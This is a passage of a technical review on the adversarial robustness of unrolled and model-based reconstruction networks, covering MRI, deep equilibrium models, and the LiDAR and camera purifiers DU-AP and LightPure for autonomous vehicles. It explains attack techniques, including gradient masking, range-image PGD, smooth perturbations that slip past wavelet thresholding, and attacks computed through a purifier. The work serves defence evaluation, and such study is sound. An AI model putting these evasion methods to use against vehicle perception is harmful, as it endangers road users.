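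The table shows results for total variation and three of the networks. The U-Net, a standard image-to-image network, cleans up a rough initial reconstruction. The fully learned network has no fixed component based on the scanner. The unrolled network alternates a U-Net with data-consistency steps. Each cell gives the average error as a percentage of the true image's magnitude, first without an attack and then under the largest attack listed for that task.

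| Task and attack size | Total variation | U-Net | Fully learned | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-shaped signals, 6% | 0.0 → 17.2 | 2.5 → 18.3 | 1.0 → 16.4 | 0.5 → 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 10% | 15.3 → 50.9 | 9.8 → 25.1 | 7.6 → 18.3 | 2.5 → 18.1 |
| Simulated scans of ellipses, 8% | 0.4 → 20.7 | 2.9 → 20.4 | 1.8 → 20.6 | 1.5 → 19.0 |
| Knee MRI, 2.5% | 8.4 → 13.0 | 8.2 → 9.8 | 8.0 → 10.2 | 7.1 → 9.2 |

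Genzel and colleagues concluded that networks can be about as robust as classical methods, and on the digits and knee scans the networks were clearly better. Random noise harmed both total variation and the networks much less than attacks of the same size did. On the digits, for instance, 10% random noise raised the unrolled network's error only to 7.3%.

The unrolled network has the lowest error under attack, or ties for it, in every row, but it also starts with a lower error than the other networks. On the digits, the attack adds 15.6 percentage points to its error, compared with 15.3 for the U-Net and 10.6 for the fully learned network. On the knee scans, the attack adds 2.1 points for the unrolled network, 1.7 for the U-Net and 2.2 for the fully learned network. The data-consistency steps made reconstructions more accurate but not consistently less sensitive to attack.

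Genzel and colleagues also found that an unrolled network could become unstable if its training data contained no noise. They trained one version on noisy measurements of the digits and another on exact measurements. The second version's error rose sharply at an attack size of about 15%. A network trained only on exact measurements can learn to rely on tiny details in them, which an attacker can change.

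This finding matters for LiDAR super-resolution. Genzel and colleagues point out that researchers often create training pairs by deleting measurements from a full scan, so the remaining measurements match the full scan exactly. A sparse LiDAR scan made by deleting rows from a dense one also matches it exactly. An unrolled LiDAR network trained on such pairs may have the same weakness unless its designers add noise to the sparse scans.

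Random noise helped here, although Goodfellow and colleagues found that it gave their digit classifier essentially no protection. Genzel and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. A reconstruction can change gradually with its input, whereas a classifier has to switch from one label to another at some boundary, and an attacker only needs to push the input across it.

They demonstrated this by placing a digit classifier after several reconstruction methods and attacking the two together. With every method, accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations and then fell to zero as the attack grew. The reconstructed images in their example still looked like a 9 to a person, but the classifier labeled them as other digits. Even total variation, which has a proof of robustness, did not protect the classifier. A vehicle has the same arrangement when a detector or segmentation network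 processes a reconstructed scan, so a small reconstruction error under attack does not show that perception is safe.

### What later image studies add

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, note that later studies have continued to produce conflicting findings about which methods are stable. One study they discuss found both networks and classical methods vulnerable to attacks tailored to them.

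Their own attack tries to insert a short white line in the middle of the image while leaving the rest unchanged. The loss therefore has two parts. One compares the attacked reconstruction with the desired picture inside the line, and the other compares it with the original reconstruction everywhere else. Over 150 steps, the attack minimises the sum while keeping each change to the measurements tiny.

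Buğday and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on two pretrained networks, a U-Net and VarNet, an unrolled network. On a common similarity measure, where 1 means identical, the original and attacked brain reconstructions scored 0.68 on average for the U-Net and 0.98 for VarNet. The attacker wants everything except the line to stay the same, so a high score may mean that the attack was precise, and VarNet's higher score doesn't show that it is more robust.

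These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Genzel and colleagues, who measured error over the whole image and acknowledged that such measures can miss small but important features. A false line in an image adds little to the average error, and so does a cyclist missing from a LiDAR scan.

Buğday and colleagues also point to theorems showing that instability comes from what the scanner does not measure. As in the least-squares example, a method that recovers barely measured details also amplifies tiny changes in its input, so better reconstruction can increase the risk of invented details. Genzel and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed which frequencies the scanner skipped. When it skipped whole lines of frequencies, attacks produced line-shaped artefacts in reconstructions from both total variation and a network. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from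 the sensor, and a different architecture or better training cannot fully remove it.

To separate structure from training, a study would need to give an unrolled and a purely data-driven network similar numbers of parameters, the same data and the same training, and then attack each one directly. Recent studies supply parts of such a comparison:

- *Physics-Informed Deep Unrolled Network for Portable MR Image Reconstruction* (2025) compared several unrolled networks with a U-Net and a transformer. All of them had 100 rounds of training with the same optimiser and loss function. The scores measured image quality, so they concern accuracy and not resistance to attack.
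- *LAMA-Net* (2025) introduced a reconstruction network designed to converge and reported that it was more stable than its rivals under random noise and local changes such as an added tumour. All the networks trained on clean data. Given what Genzel and colleagues found about noiseless training, the rivals might have done better with some noise in theirs.
- *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) kept the structure fixed and varied the training. It trained a U-Net to sharpen blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, once with ordinary squared error and once with a method that prepares the network for shifts in the data. The second version had lower errors at every noise level and was less sensitive to changes in its input. The noise in this test was random.

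The clearest evidence in favour of structure comes from an older paper, *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018), which compared two small image classifiers built to differ only in how they compute a sparse representation of the image. One uses a simple thresholding step per layer, much as an ordinary network would, while the other unrolls an iterative solver. The unrolled network was consistently more robust to FGSM, but FGSM is a single-step attack, so the advantage might shrink under a stronger one.

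Kouni's comparison of two unrolled networks does not show whether unrolling itself makes a network more robust.

### When a solver hides the gradient

A network can also seem robust because the attack on it was poor. This is a particular risk for deep equilibrium models. The usual way to compute their gradient is to differentiate the equilibrium equation, $s^\star = f(s^\star; x)$, and ignore the solver's steps. This gradient is correct only if the solver reached an equilibrium.

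A model with a single number as its state shows what can go wrong. Let $f(s; x) = as + bx$, so that differentiating the equilibrium equation gives

$$\frac{ds^\star}{dx} = \frac{b}{1 - a}$$

Suppose the solver starts from zero and repeats the step eight times. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the formula gives a gradient of 1, while the output after eight steps has a gradient of 0.57. The formula still gets the sign right, which is enough for a sign-based attack. With $a = 1.1$, the iterations move away from the equilibrium, and the formula gives $-1$ when the true gradient is $+1.14$. An attacker who used the formula would push the input in the wrong direction and might even help the model.

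Something similar happened in 2022 tests on CIFAR-10. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu trained equilibrium models adversarially and allowed attacks to change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. In one model, the solver stopped after eight iterations, far from an equilibrium. The table shows how often this model classified images correctly.

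| Attack on the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps, usual gradient | 80.0% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, usual gradient | 80.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps, gradient through a few extra unrolled steps | 37.1% |
| Square attack, which uses no gradients | 6.0% |

Anyone who ran only the standard attack would have concluded that the model was almost immune. The Square attack needs only the model's outputs. It tries changes to the image and keeps those that help, so a misleading gradient cannot affect it. A gradient-based attack uses more information, so it should normally be at least as strong. When it does much worse, testers have reason to suspect that the gradient is misleading.

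Running the solver for longer restored the equilibrium but did not fully solve the problem. The model can also answer from any of the solver's intermediate states, and a defender may stop early if the answers there seem more robust. In one model that ran for 50 iterations, an early answer was still correct for 75% of images under the standard attack, which targets the final state. When Yang and colleagues directed the attack through intermediate states instead, accuracy fell to 12%.

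They therefore attacked the final, intermediate and averaged states and reported the lowest accuracy for the best defence. The next table compares the results with published figures for ordinary networks of the same size. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes the Square attack.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
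| Equilibrium model, large | 10 million | 79.7% | 47.1% | 48.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| Equilibrium model, extra large | 48 million | 81.2% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

On the lower of each network's two attack results, the equilibrium models trail ordinary networks by 1.4 points at the smaller size and 0.5 points at the larger. They are about as robust, and somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. The networks compared match in size but not in every detail of training.

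Searching for an equilibrium does not in itself defend a network against adversarial attacks. An equilibrium model trained without adversarial training classified 92.5% of unaltered images correctly, but none of the images attacked with ten-step PGD. These equilibrium models are not model-based, so the result may not carry over to model-based networks.

In a follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make better use of the iterations. They included random intermediate states in the training loss and repeatedly adjusted the input while the solver was running to make the model's predictions more decisive. To test the models, they combined eight intermediate states, nine lengths of unrolling and two step sizes into 144 attacks, and reported the worst result. Standard attacks on the final state had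 overstated accuracy by 0.9 to 5.7 points.

The best model kept 51.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.1% for a ResNet-18. Both were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked inputs. The result again depended heavily on the training method. With the more basic adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the same two additions reduced the equilibrium model's accuracy from 47.6% to 43.8%.

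The 51.5% may be slightly too high, since the attacks did not try to approximate a gradient through the repeated adjustments of the input. But accuracy under the Square attack was 67% on a sample of 1,000 images, so there was no sign of the severe problem seen in 2022.

Any defence that runs an iterative solver needs this kind of check, because the solver may stop before it converges, or memory limits may force the tester to approximate its gradient. Adaptive step sizes can also produce misleading gradients. Yang and colleagues mention that researchers found such gradients in neural ordinary differential equations, a related family of networks whose solvers choose their own step sizes. The Lyapunov-stable equilibrium models of Chu and colleagues did well under standard attacks, and that result needs the same check.

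A tester can begin by adding a gradient-free attack and increasing the perturbation until accuracy collapses. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker can change the image almost without limit, the attack has failed. The tester should also differentiate through the solver's actual steps where possible and attack its intermediate states, because a gradient-free attack may run out of attempts before it finds a weakness.

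An unrolled network with a small, fixed number of layers is easier to test because automatic differentiation gives the gradient of its actual output without assuming convergence. The exceptions are steps such as clustering or rounding points to a grid, for which the attacker needs a smooth substitute.

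## Tests on driving data and on one vehicle

Most of the evidence from driving data comes from two unrolled purifiers. DU-AP (deep unrolled adversarial purification), which Gkillas and colleagues presented in 2025, purifies LiDAR data, and LightPure (Kapsali, Gkillas and Lalos, 2026) purifies camera images. The two methods share designers, so good results for one do not independently confirm the other. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes both methods for the GuardAI project.

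### How DU-AP cleans a range image

A super-resolution network has to fill in missing rows. A purifier receives a complete scan and has to decide which readings to distrust. DU-AP looks for the range image $Y$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|Y_n - Y\|^2 + \lambda R(Y) + \mu\|\nabla_h Y\|^2$$

where $Y_n$ is the scan it receives, attacked or not. The first term keeps the result close to that scan, and $R$ penalises unrealistic scans. The last term penalises differences between horizontal neighbours, written $\nabla_h Y$, because adjacent laser directions usually hit the same surface.

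Half-quadratic splitting, the same trick as in super-resolution, gives the penalty $R$ its own copy of the image, $B$, and adds a charge of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|Y - B\|^2$ for disagreement. The smoothness term ties every pixel to its neighbours, so an exact solution for $Y$ would mean solving for a whole row at once. DU-AP takes a single gradient step of size $\eta$ instead:

$$Y^{k+1} = Y^k - \eta\Big[(Y^k - Y_n) + \beta\,(Y^k - B^k) + \mu\,\nabla_h^\top\nabla_h Y^k\Big]$$

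(Here $\mu$ absorbs the factor of 2 from differentiating the last term.) The learned denoiser then produces the next copy, $B^{k+1} = G_\theta(Y^{k+1})$. DU-AP unrolls five rounds into five layers, with about 50,000 learned parameters in total.

For a pixel in column $j$, $\nabla_h^\top\nabla_h Y$ is $2Y_j - Y_{j-1} - Y_{j+1}$, which is zero when the pixel equals the average of its neighbours. The scan covers a full circle, so the calculation treats the first and last columns as neighbours.

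Suppose a wall stands 10 m away and an attacker has changed one pixel to 10.6 m. The settings are $\eta = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.25$, and the denoiser outputs 10.1 m for that pixel. The estimate starts at the received scan, so the data term is zero. The denoiser term is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and the smoothness term is $0.25 \times (21.2 - 20) = 0.3$. Their sum is 0.55, so the pixel moves by $0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.275$ m, to 10.325 m. If the denoiser output and the neighbouring pixels don't change, it stays there, because the data term then cancels the other two.

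So the update removes a little under half of the false distance in this example. The pull towards the received scan stops the purifier from generating a scene unrelated to the scan. But when the scan has been attacked, it also pulls the result towards the attacker's values, as happens in super-resolution.

The smoothness term can also introduce errors. For example, suppose a pixel on the edge of a pedestrian at 10 m has another pedestrian pixel on one side and a wall at 19 m on the other. The pixel has not been attacked, and the sensor and the denoiser agree on 10 m. The smoothness term is $0.25 \times (20 - 29) = -2.25$, which moves the pixel 1.1 m towards the wall in one step. In the attacked pixel, the same term contributed a correction of only 15 cm. A squared penalty penalizes a real depth edge much more heavily than a subtle attack, and the learned parts of the network have to compensate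 for this.

### A slip in the formula

The update printed by Pikoulis and colleagues has $+\beta B^k$ as its middle part instead of $\beta(Y^k - B^k)$, repeating a sign error in the 2025 paper. On an untouched stretch of wall where the received scan, the estimate and the denoiser's proposal are all 10 m, the corrected update leaves the pixel unchanged, but the printed one subtracts $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 2.5$ m, so a clean scan would shrink towards the sensor.

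The results suggest that the software doesn't behave like this. The code may contain the correct step, or the trained denoiser may output an estimate of the disturbance, $Y - B$, instead of a clean scan. In the second case the printed formula works as it stands, and training could produce such a denoiser because the network's weights can adapt to the surrounding arithmetic. But it would then be misleading to describe $G_\theta$ as a step that suppresses perturbations while preserving the scene, since a plot of its output would show the estimated disturbance instead of the street.

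The slip is a small point in favor of model-based design, because a reader can find such an error by comparing two lines of algebra, while a generic network has no objective to compare its layers with. It also shows that the published equations are far from a full account of the trained network. The smoothness step is ambiguous in the same way. DU-AP implements it with a learned one-dimensional filter, and training can change the pattern $(-1, 2, -1)$ into one that no longer smooths.

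### Attacking the range image directly

Researchers had mostly designed LiDAR attacks for the point cloud. Pikoulis and colleagues explain that such attacks are much less effective against networks that work on range images, because converting the point cloud to an image rounds points to a grid. With 1,024 columns, each column is about 6 cm wide at a distance of 10 m. If an attacker moves a point 2 cm sideways, it will often stay in the same pixel at practically the same range, so the network's input barely changes.

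Gkillas and colleagues therefore attack the range image itself. With $Y_c$ for the clean scan, $f$ for the segmentation network and $z$ for the true labels, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; L_{\text{seg}}\big(f(Y_c + \Delta),\, z\big) - \rho\,\|\Delta\|^2 \quad \text{with } |\Delta_{ij}| \le \epsilon$$

using PGD. In their comparison, perturbations of this kind lowered segmentation scores substantially more than perturbations computed in three dimensions.

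This is a stricter digital test than the older attacks, though not necessarily a more realistic one. An attacker would have to change numbers inside the vehicle's software after the conversion, or control the distance reading in tens of thousands of separate directions. Pikoulis and colleagues also define $\epsilon$ as the largest change per pixel without giving a unit. The unit matters because a change of 6 cm would be hard to tell from sensor noise, while 6 m could move a pedestrian from the kerb to the middle of the road.

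The attack seems fairly mild. The penalty $\rho\|\Delta\|^2$ discourages large perturbations even within the permitted range. At $\epsilon = 6$, the undefended segmentation network kept around 70% of its clean score on both benchmarks, whereas ten steps of PGD reduced the undefended equilibrium model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. This comparison is only a hint, because segmenting laser scans is a different task from classifying images.

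### Results on two benchmarks

Gkillas and colleagues compared DU-AP with two other defences on SemanticPOSS and SemanticKITTI. One of them, ATOP, combines purification with adversarial training. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generative model is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real data. ATOP has about 5 million parameters, more than the 4 million in the segmentation network it protects on SemanticKITTI. DU-AP has 0.05 million parameters, which adds roughly 1% to the size of that segmentation network.

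The comparison lists the other defence as adversarial training, a slight simplification. The defence comes from *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++* (Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which added general adversarial samples to the training set and gave the network extra features describing the local shape of surfaces. Its score therefore reflects changes to both the network and its training, and does not show how well the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues would work against the same PGD attack.

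The table shows average IoU at $\epsilon = 6$. The share recovered is the part of the lost IoU that a defence wins back:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{defended}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{IoU}_{\text{clean}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{attacked}}}$$

| Condition | Parameters of the defence | SemanticPOSS IoU | Share recovered | SemanticKITTI IoU | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
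| No attack | none | 0.527 | – | 0.647 | – |
| Attack, no defence | none | 0.365 | 0% | 0.469 | 0% |
| Attack, adversarial training | none added | 0.431 | 41% | 0.557 | 49% |
| Attack, GAN purifier | 5 million | 0.445 | 49% | 0.574 | 59% |
| Attack, DU-AP | 0.05 million | 0.460 | 59% | 0.593 | 70% |

DU-AP has the highest average on both datasets. Across all the attack sizes in the paper, the share it recovers is 57 to 59% on SemanticPOSS and 69 to 74% on SemanticKITTI. Gkillas and colleagues describe the recovery on SemanticPOSS as over 60%, slightly more than their scores support. For adversarial training, the share is only approximate, because the calculation uses the original network's clean score and a retrained network has its own.

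DU-AP leads the GAN purifier by 0.015 on one dataset and 0.019 on the other. Gkillas and colleagues give no error bars, so it is unclear whether retraining the purifiers from different random starting weights could reverse the order. DU-AP leads at all three attack sizes on SemanticKITTI, which makes a fluke less likely, but those scores may well come from the same trained networks. The safer reading is that DU-AP does about as well as a purifier 100 times its size, or a little better, which is already useful for a car's computer.

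However, DU-AP and ATOP differ in size and training as well as structure, so the comparison is not good evidence that the model-based structure provides the robustness.

### Cars, people and fences

Averages over classes hide large differences. The next table gives IoU on SemanticPOSS at $\epsilon = 6$ for seven of the thirteen classes.

| Class | No attack | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | GAN purifier | DU-AP |
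|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.765 | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.743 |
| Rider | 0.271 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.163 | 0.204 |
| Car | 0.787 | 0.417 | 0.671 | 0.528 | 0.547 |
| Bike | 0.550 | 0.496 | 0.469 | 0.529 | 0.542 |
| Traffic sign | 0.231 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.162 | 0.174 |
| Fence | 0.503 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Rubbish bin | 0.422 | 0.016 | 0.122 | 0.271 | 0.304 |

DU-AP is the best of the three defences in nine of the thirteen classes. It recovers 77% of the loss for people and 85% for bikes, although the attack had not damaged either class very much.

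Cars are the important exception. The attack lowered their IoU by 0.370, more than for any other class except rubbish bins. DU-AP recovered only 35% of that loss, while adversarial training recovered 69%. If a network misses about as many car points as it wrongly adds, the IoU of 0.547 with DU-AP means it labels 71% of the true car points correctly, compared with 80% with adversarial training (an IoU of 0.671) and 88% without an attack. An operator who cared most about other vehicles would have reason to prefer the adversarially trained network in this test.

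Adversarial training has the opposite weakness. It scores lower on bikes and fences than the attacked network with no defence, and makes practically no difference for traffic signs. The two approaches might work well together, since a purifier can also be placed in front of a retrained network.

### The demo vehicle

Gkillas and colleagues also tested DU-AP on an experimental car. The car carries a 16-channel Velodyne LiDAR, satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a compact computer for embedded systems. They collected data on a 20-minute urban route and compared the segmentation of clean, attacked and purified scans.

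The segmentation network was LENet, a lightweight network trained on SemanticKITTI. The scans from the new route had no labels, so the researchers could not fine-tune LENet on them or measure its accuracy. They used LENet's predictions on the clean scans in place of true labels. They chose smaller attacks because they expected a network to be easier to fool on unfamiliar data.

| Attack size $\epsilon$ | No defence | Adversarial training | GAN purifier | DU-AP | Share recovered by DU-AP |
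|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.461 | 0.501 | 0.541 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.361 | 0.384 | 0.412 | 0.437 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.357 | 0.387 | 0.401 | 11% |

The clean score is 1 by definition, because the network's segmentation of the clean scans is the reference. DU-AP is again the best of the three, but most of the damage remains. Even under the weakest attack, the segmentation of the purified scans overlaps with the clean one by just over half.

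Part of the fall from 59 or 70% to between 11 and 18% comes from how the results were scored. If LENet labels a bush as a fence in the clean scan and as a wall in the attacked one, the attack adds no error on a benchmark with true labels, because both answers are wrong. On the demo vehicle's data, the change counts as a new error. This makes the losses in the denominator larger, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with those on the benchmarks. In absolute terms, DU-AP raised IoU by 0.076 to 0.104 on the route, not far from the 0.095 and 0.124 on the benchmarks.

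Unfamiliar data probably explain some of the rest, because LENet was trained on 64-channel scans but received 16-channel ones. In the super-resolution tests by Gkillas, Piperigkos and Lalos, a segmentation network scored 0.12 for people on raw 16-channel scans, so the clean predictions used as ground truth on this route may also have been poor for pedestrians. In that case, a high score would mean only that the purifier had restored the network's usual predictions, including its mistakes.

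The scoring also puts adversarial training at a disadvantage. A retrained network will disagree with the original in some places even on clean scans, and every disagreement counts as an error, including where the retrained network is right. Gkillas and colleagues attribute adversarial training's weak results to its dependence on labelled data from the same environment, and say DU-AP generalises better because of its structure. They may be right, but the table can't separate that explanation from the effect of scoring against the original network's labels.

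The researchers added all the perturbations digitally to range images and did not test physical attacks, such as shining a laser at the sensor or placing an object by the road. They also did not measure the car's driving, so the trial does not show whether a recovery of 0.1 in IoU would have changed a braking decision. It does show that an unrolled purifier and a segmentation network can run together on automotive hardware and process scans from real streets, which none of the adversarial tests on simulated signals or small photographs could show.

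### Clean scans, adaptive attacks and latency

Almost every scan that a car records is free of attack, and a purifier without an attack detector processes them all. Gkillas and colleagues do not report how DU-AP affects the segmentation of clean scans. Suppose it lowers IoU by 0.01 on each clean scan and raises it by 0.095 on each attacked one, as it did on SemanticPOSS. It would then raise the average only if attackers had altered more than about 10% of all scans. A rare attack can be catastrophic, so a safety engineer would not judge a defence by its average alone, but would still need to know how much it worsens the segmentation of clean scans. The example of the pedestrian's edge gives a specific reason to expect some loss.

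A purifier can lower a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. Pikoulis and colleagues report this effect for VisionGuard, a diffusion-based purifier for drone images that is also part of GuardAI. With VisionGuard, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 70.9% on aerial photographs and from 93.8% to 89.8% on CIFAR-10. DU-AP works quite differently, so these figures do not predict how much it would lower accuracy.

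Gkillas and colleagues computed the PGD attack against the segmentation network alone and report no adaptive attack, so the recovery shares measure protection against an attacker who doesn't know that DU-AP is in use.

Gkillas and colleagues describe DU-AP as suitable for real-time use and point to its parameter count, but they give no measured processing time. Parameter count is only loosely related to processing time, because a convolutional network applies each weight at every pixel. With 50,000 weights and a 64-by-1,024 range image, it performs about 3.3 billion multiplications if all layers work at full resolution. If the five rounds share their weights, it performs five times as many multiplications with the same number of parameters. The 400 frames per second that Savva and colleagues quote are for the super-resolution network, not for DU-AP.

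Later publications have not filled these gaps. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists the DU-AP paper under the 2025 IEEE International Conference on Image Processing. In a January 2026 account, Pikoulis and colleagues describe the same experiments and name more datasets, more rival defences, stronger white-box attacks, black-box attacks and lower latency as future work.

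### Scans that were never clean

DU-AP is designed for real scans with a small disturbance added. Two of its designers have also helped develop an attack that does not fit this assumption, described in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026). The attack generates an entire scan from scratch, with no limit on how far it can be from any real scan.

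The researchers generate scans with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic scan appears. A map of labels specifies what the scene should contain. The early steps run normally so that the layout of the street can form. Each later step ends with a small extra move, of fixed length $s$, in the direction that most increases the segmentation network's loss. A larger $s$ produces more segmentation errors. To see what the extra moves change, the researchers generate a second scan from the same starting noise without them.

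On SemanticKITTI, the resulting scans misled two segmentation networks, RangeNet++ and CENet, and attacks made for one also worked on the other. The errors are a little harder to interpret than those from PGD because the attack treats the label map as correct even if the extra moves reshape a car until it no longer looks like one. In that case, a network that stops labeling it a car has not really made a mistake.

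A synthetic scan is difficult for a purifier like DU-AP because there is no clean original to recover. DU-AP's data term would keep the output close to the synthetic scan, and the scan would contain few of the irregularities that the denoiser learned to remove, since the diffusion model that generated it was built to avoid them. However, an attacker would need to replace the vehicle's whole LiDAR stream, which requires more access than altering a few readings.

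### LightPure for camera images

LightPure applies the unrolled approach to photographs. Pikoulis and colleagues list the paper by Kapsali, Gkillas and Lalos as submitted to the 28th International Conference on Pattern Recognition. *LightPure* (2024) presents an unrelated purifier of the same name, which uses a diffusion model and is intended for mobile devices. It also gives a practical reason for purification in general, which is that the operator of an autonomous system may be unable to retrain a proprietary classifier.

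Its objective has two penalties instead of one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|X_n - X\|^2 + \lambda R(X) + \gamma Q(X)$$

$X_n$ is the camera image, with colour values between 0 and 1. A learned denoiser again replaces $R$. $Q$ is based on a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and several layers of finer detail. In ordinary photographs, most fine-detail values are close to zero, and a few large ones mark edges. Pikoulis and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations tend to appear as many small values spread over the fine layers, so shrinking small values should remove much of the attack while preserving the edges.

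Each round has three steps. With $Z$ for the denoiser's copy of the image and $U$ for the wavelet copy, the data step is a weighted average:

$$X = \frac{X_n + \beta Z + \beta U}{1 + 2\beta}$$

The wavelet step transforms $X$, shrinks the detail values towards zero by a threshold, as ISTA does, and transforms back to obtain the new $U$. The thresholds differ between layers of detail. The learned step computes $Z = G_\theta(X)$ to restore texture that the wavelet step has weakened. LightPure repeats the three steps a fixed number of times.

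Two neighbouring pixels are enough to follow the arithmetic. Both belong to a patch of road with brightness 0.50, and an attacker has changed them to 0.52 and 0.48. The simplest wavelet describes the pair by its average, 0.50, and half its difference, 0.02. A threshold of 0.015 reduces the 0.02 to 0.005, and transforming back gives 0.505 and 0.495. Suppose the denoiser proposes 0.50 for the first pixel. With $\beta = 0.5$, the next data step returns

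$$\frac{0.52 + 0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.505}{2} = 0.511$$

and has removed 44% of the change. With $\beta = 2$ it returns 0.506 and removes 70%. The larger $\beta$ also gives the camera less say in the result, down from half the weight to a fifth, and this applies to clean images too.

The same threshold also alters real detail. The wavelet step changes a worn lane marking with pixel values of 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.585 and 0.415, which slightly reduces its contrast. It changes gravel with values of 0.51 and 0.49 to a uniform 0.50. Thresholds alone cannot distinguish a faint texture from a faint attack, which is the stated reason for adding the learned step.

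An attacker could get around the wavelet step by changing both pixels in a pair by the same amount. If both road pixels rise to 0.52, their average changes but their difference stays at zero, so the thresholding lets the whole perturbation through. A limit of $\epsilon = 0.02$ per pixel allows this pattern as well as the alternating one. Perturbations computed without regard to the purifier may consist mostly of fine detail, as Pikoulis and colleagues say, but an adaptive attacker could use broad, smooth changes instead.

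### Tests with a road-segmentation network

The tests used BDD100K, a large and varied collection of driving images, and YOLOP, a network that marks the drivable area and the lane lines. The researchers kept YOLOP's weights fixed and attacked it with PGD under two kinds of limit. One restricts the change to each pixel. The other restricts the overall length of the perturbation, so an attacker can concentrate it in a few places. (The printed attack formula asks for the largest value of minus the loss, which would make YOLOP better. The reported damage indicates that the experiments used the right sign.)

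For comparison, Pikoulis and colleagues tested two diffusion-based purifiers. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then removes it over many steps to try to remove the attack as well. OSCP cleans the image in one step to save time. They report that both also restored accuracy, but with hundreds of millions of parameters. LightPure adds less than 0.5% to YOLOP's parameter count.

They summarise LightPure's benefit under strong attacks as an improvement in average IoU of up to 167% for the drivable area and up to 27% for lane lines, relative to the attacked network. These percentages are not shares recovered. An improvement of 167% means that the purified score is 2.67 times the attacked one, and how good that is depends on where the attacked score started. Suppose YOLOP's clean score were 0.90:

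| Attacked IoU | Purified IoU at +167% | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 83% |

The same relative improvement could come from a purifier that leaves the drivable area mostly wrong or from one that nearly repairs it. The figure does imply that the IoU under attack was below 0.38, since IoU cannot exceed 1. Relative improvement also tends to be largest where the attack did the most damage, because the IoU under attack is the denominator.

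DU-AP's scores show that similar percentage improvements can correspond to very different shares of the lost score recovered. Measured as for LightPure, DU-AP improved the attacked score by 26% on SemanticPOSS, 26% on SemanticKITTI and 24% on the demo vehicle's data at the smallest attack size, but it recovered 59%, 70% and 18% of the loss, respectively. The 27% for lane lines is equally uninformative without the clean and attacked scores.

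LightPure processes 17.03 frames per second, or one image every 59 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 80 cm in that time. Pikoulis and colleagues call this real-time performance, but their discussion of speed does not name the hardware, and the figure may not include YOLOP's own computing time. They report that LightPure is several orders of magnitude faster than the diffusion-based purifiers. VisionGuard gives a rough idea of the difference. A version reduced specifically for small devices processed 0.32 high-resolution face images per second on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX. The two speeds are not directly comparable because the image sizes and probably the hardware differ, but LightPure is clearly fast enough to make use in a car conceivable.

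The plans for LightPure resemble those for DU-AP. Pikoulis and colleagues want to compare LightPure with more defences, test it on several driving datasets and further reduce the computation it needs. They also intend to try stronger white-box attacks and more black-box ones, but do not specify whether the white-box attacks will backpropagate through both the purifier and YOLOP or only through YOLOP.

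## Tests with adaptive attacks, physical objects and whole driving systems

The tests of DU-AP and LightPure used attacks computed against the perception network alone, applied them in software and scored that network's output. A real attacker may know about the purifier, has to act through objects or sensors, and wants the vehicle to do something dangerous. Three harder kinds of test address these conditions. An adaptive test computes the attack through the defence, to show whether the defence holds up against someone who has studied it. A physical test alters a real object or sensor, to show whether the attack survives printing, distance and changing light. A system test measures what the vehicle does, because a controller or another sensor may override the network's wrong output.

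### Computing an attack through a purifier

If a purifier $g$ stands in front of a perception network $f$, the chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs to attack the whole system:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big), \qquad u = g(x)$$

The matrix $J_g$ shows how much each purified pixel changes with each input pixel. An attack on $f$ alone does not account for this matrix, so it makes changes that the purifier will remove.

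Suppose a simple unrolled purifier starts from the received scan and runs two rounds with $\beta = 0.5$, and its denoiser shrinks one pattern of false distances to 40% of its size. After the first round, $(1 + 0.5 \times 0.4)/1.5 = 80\%$ of the pattern remains, and after the second, 77%. The denoiser keeps 90% of another pattern because it resembles real structure, so 96% of that pattern remains after both rounds. These factors are part of $J_g$, so PGD moves towards the second pattern even if the attacker doesn't know how the denoiser works.

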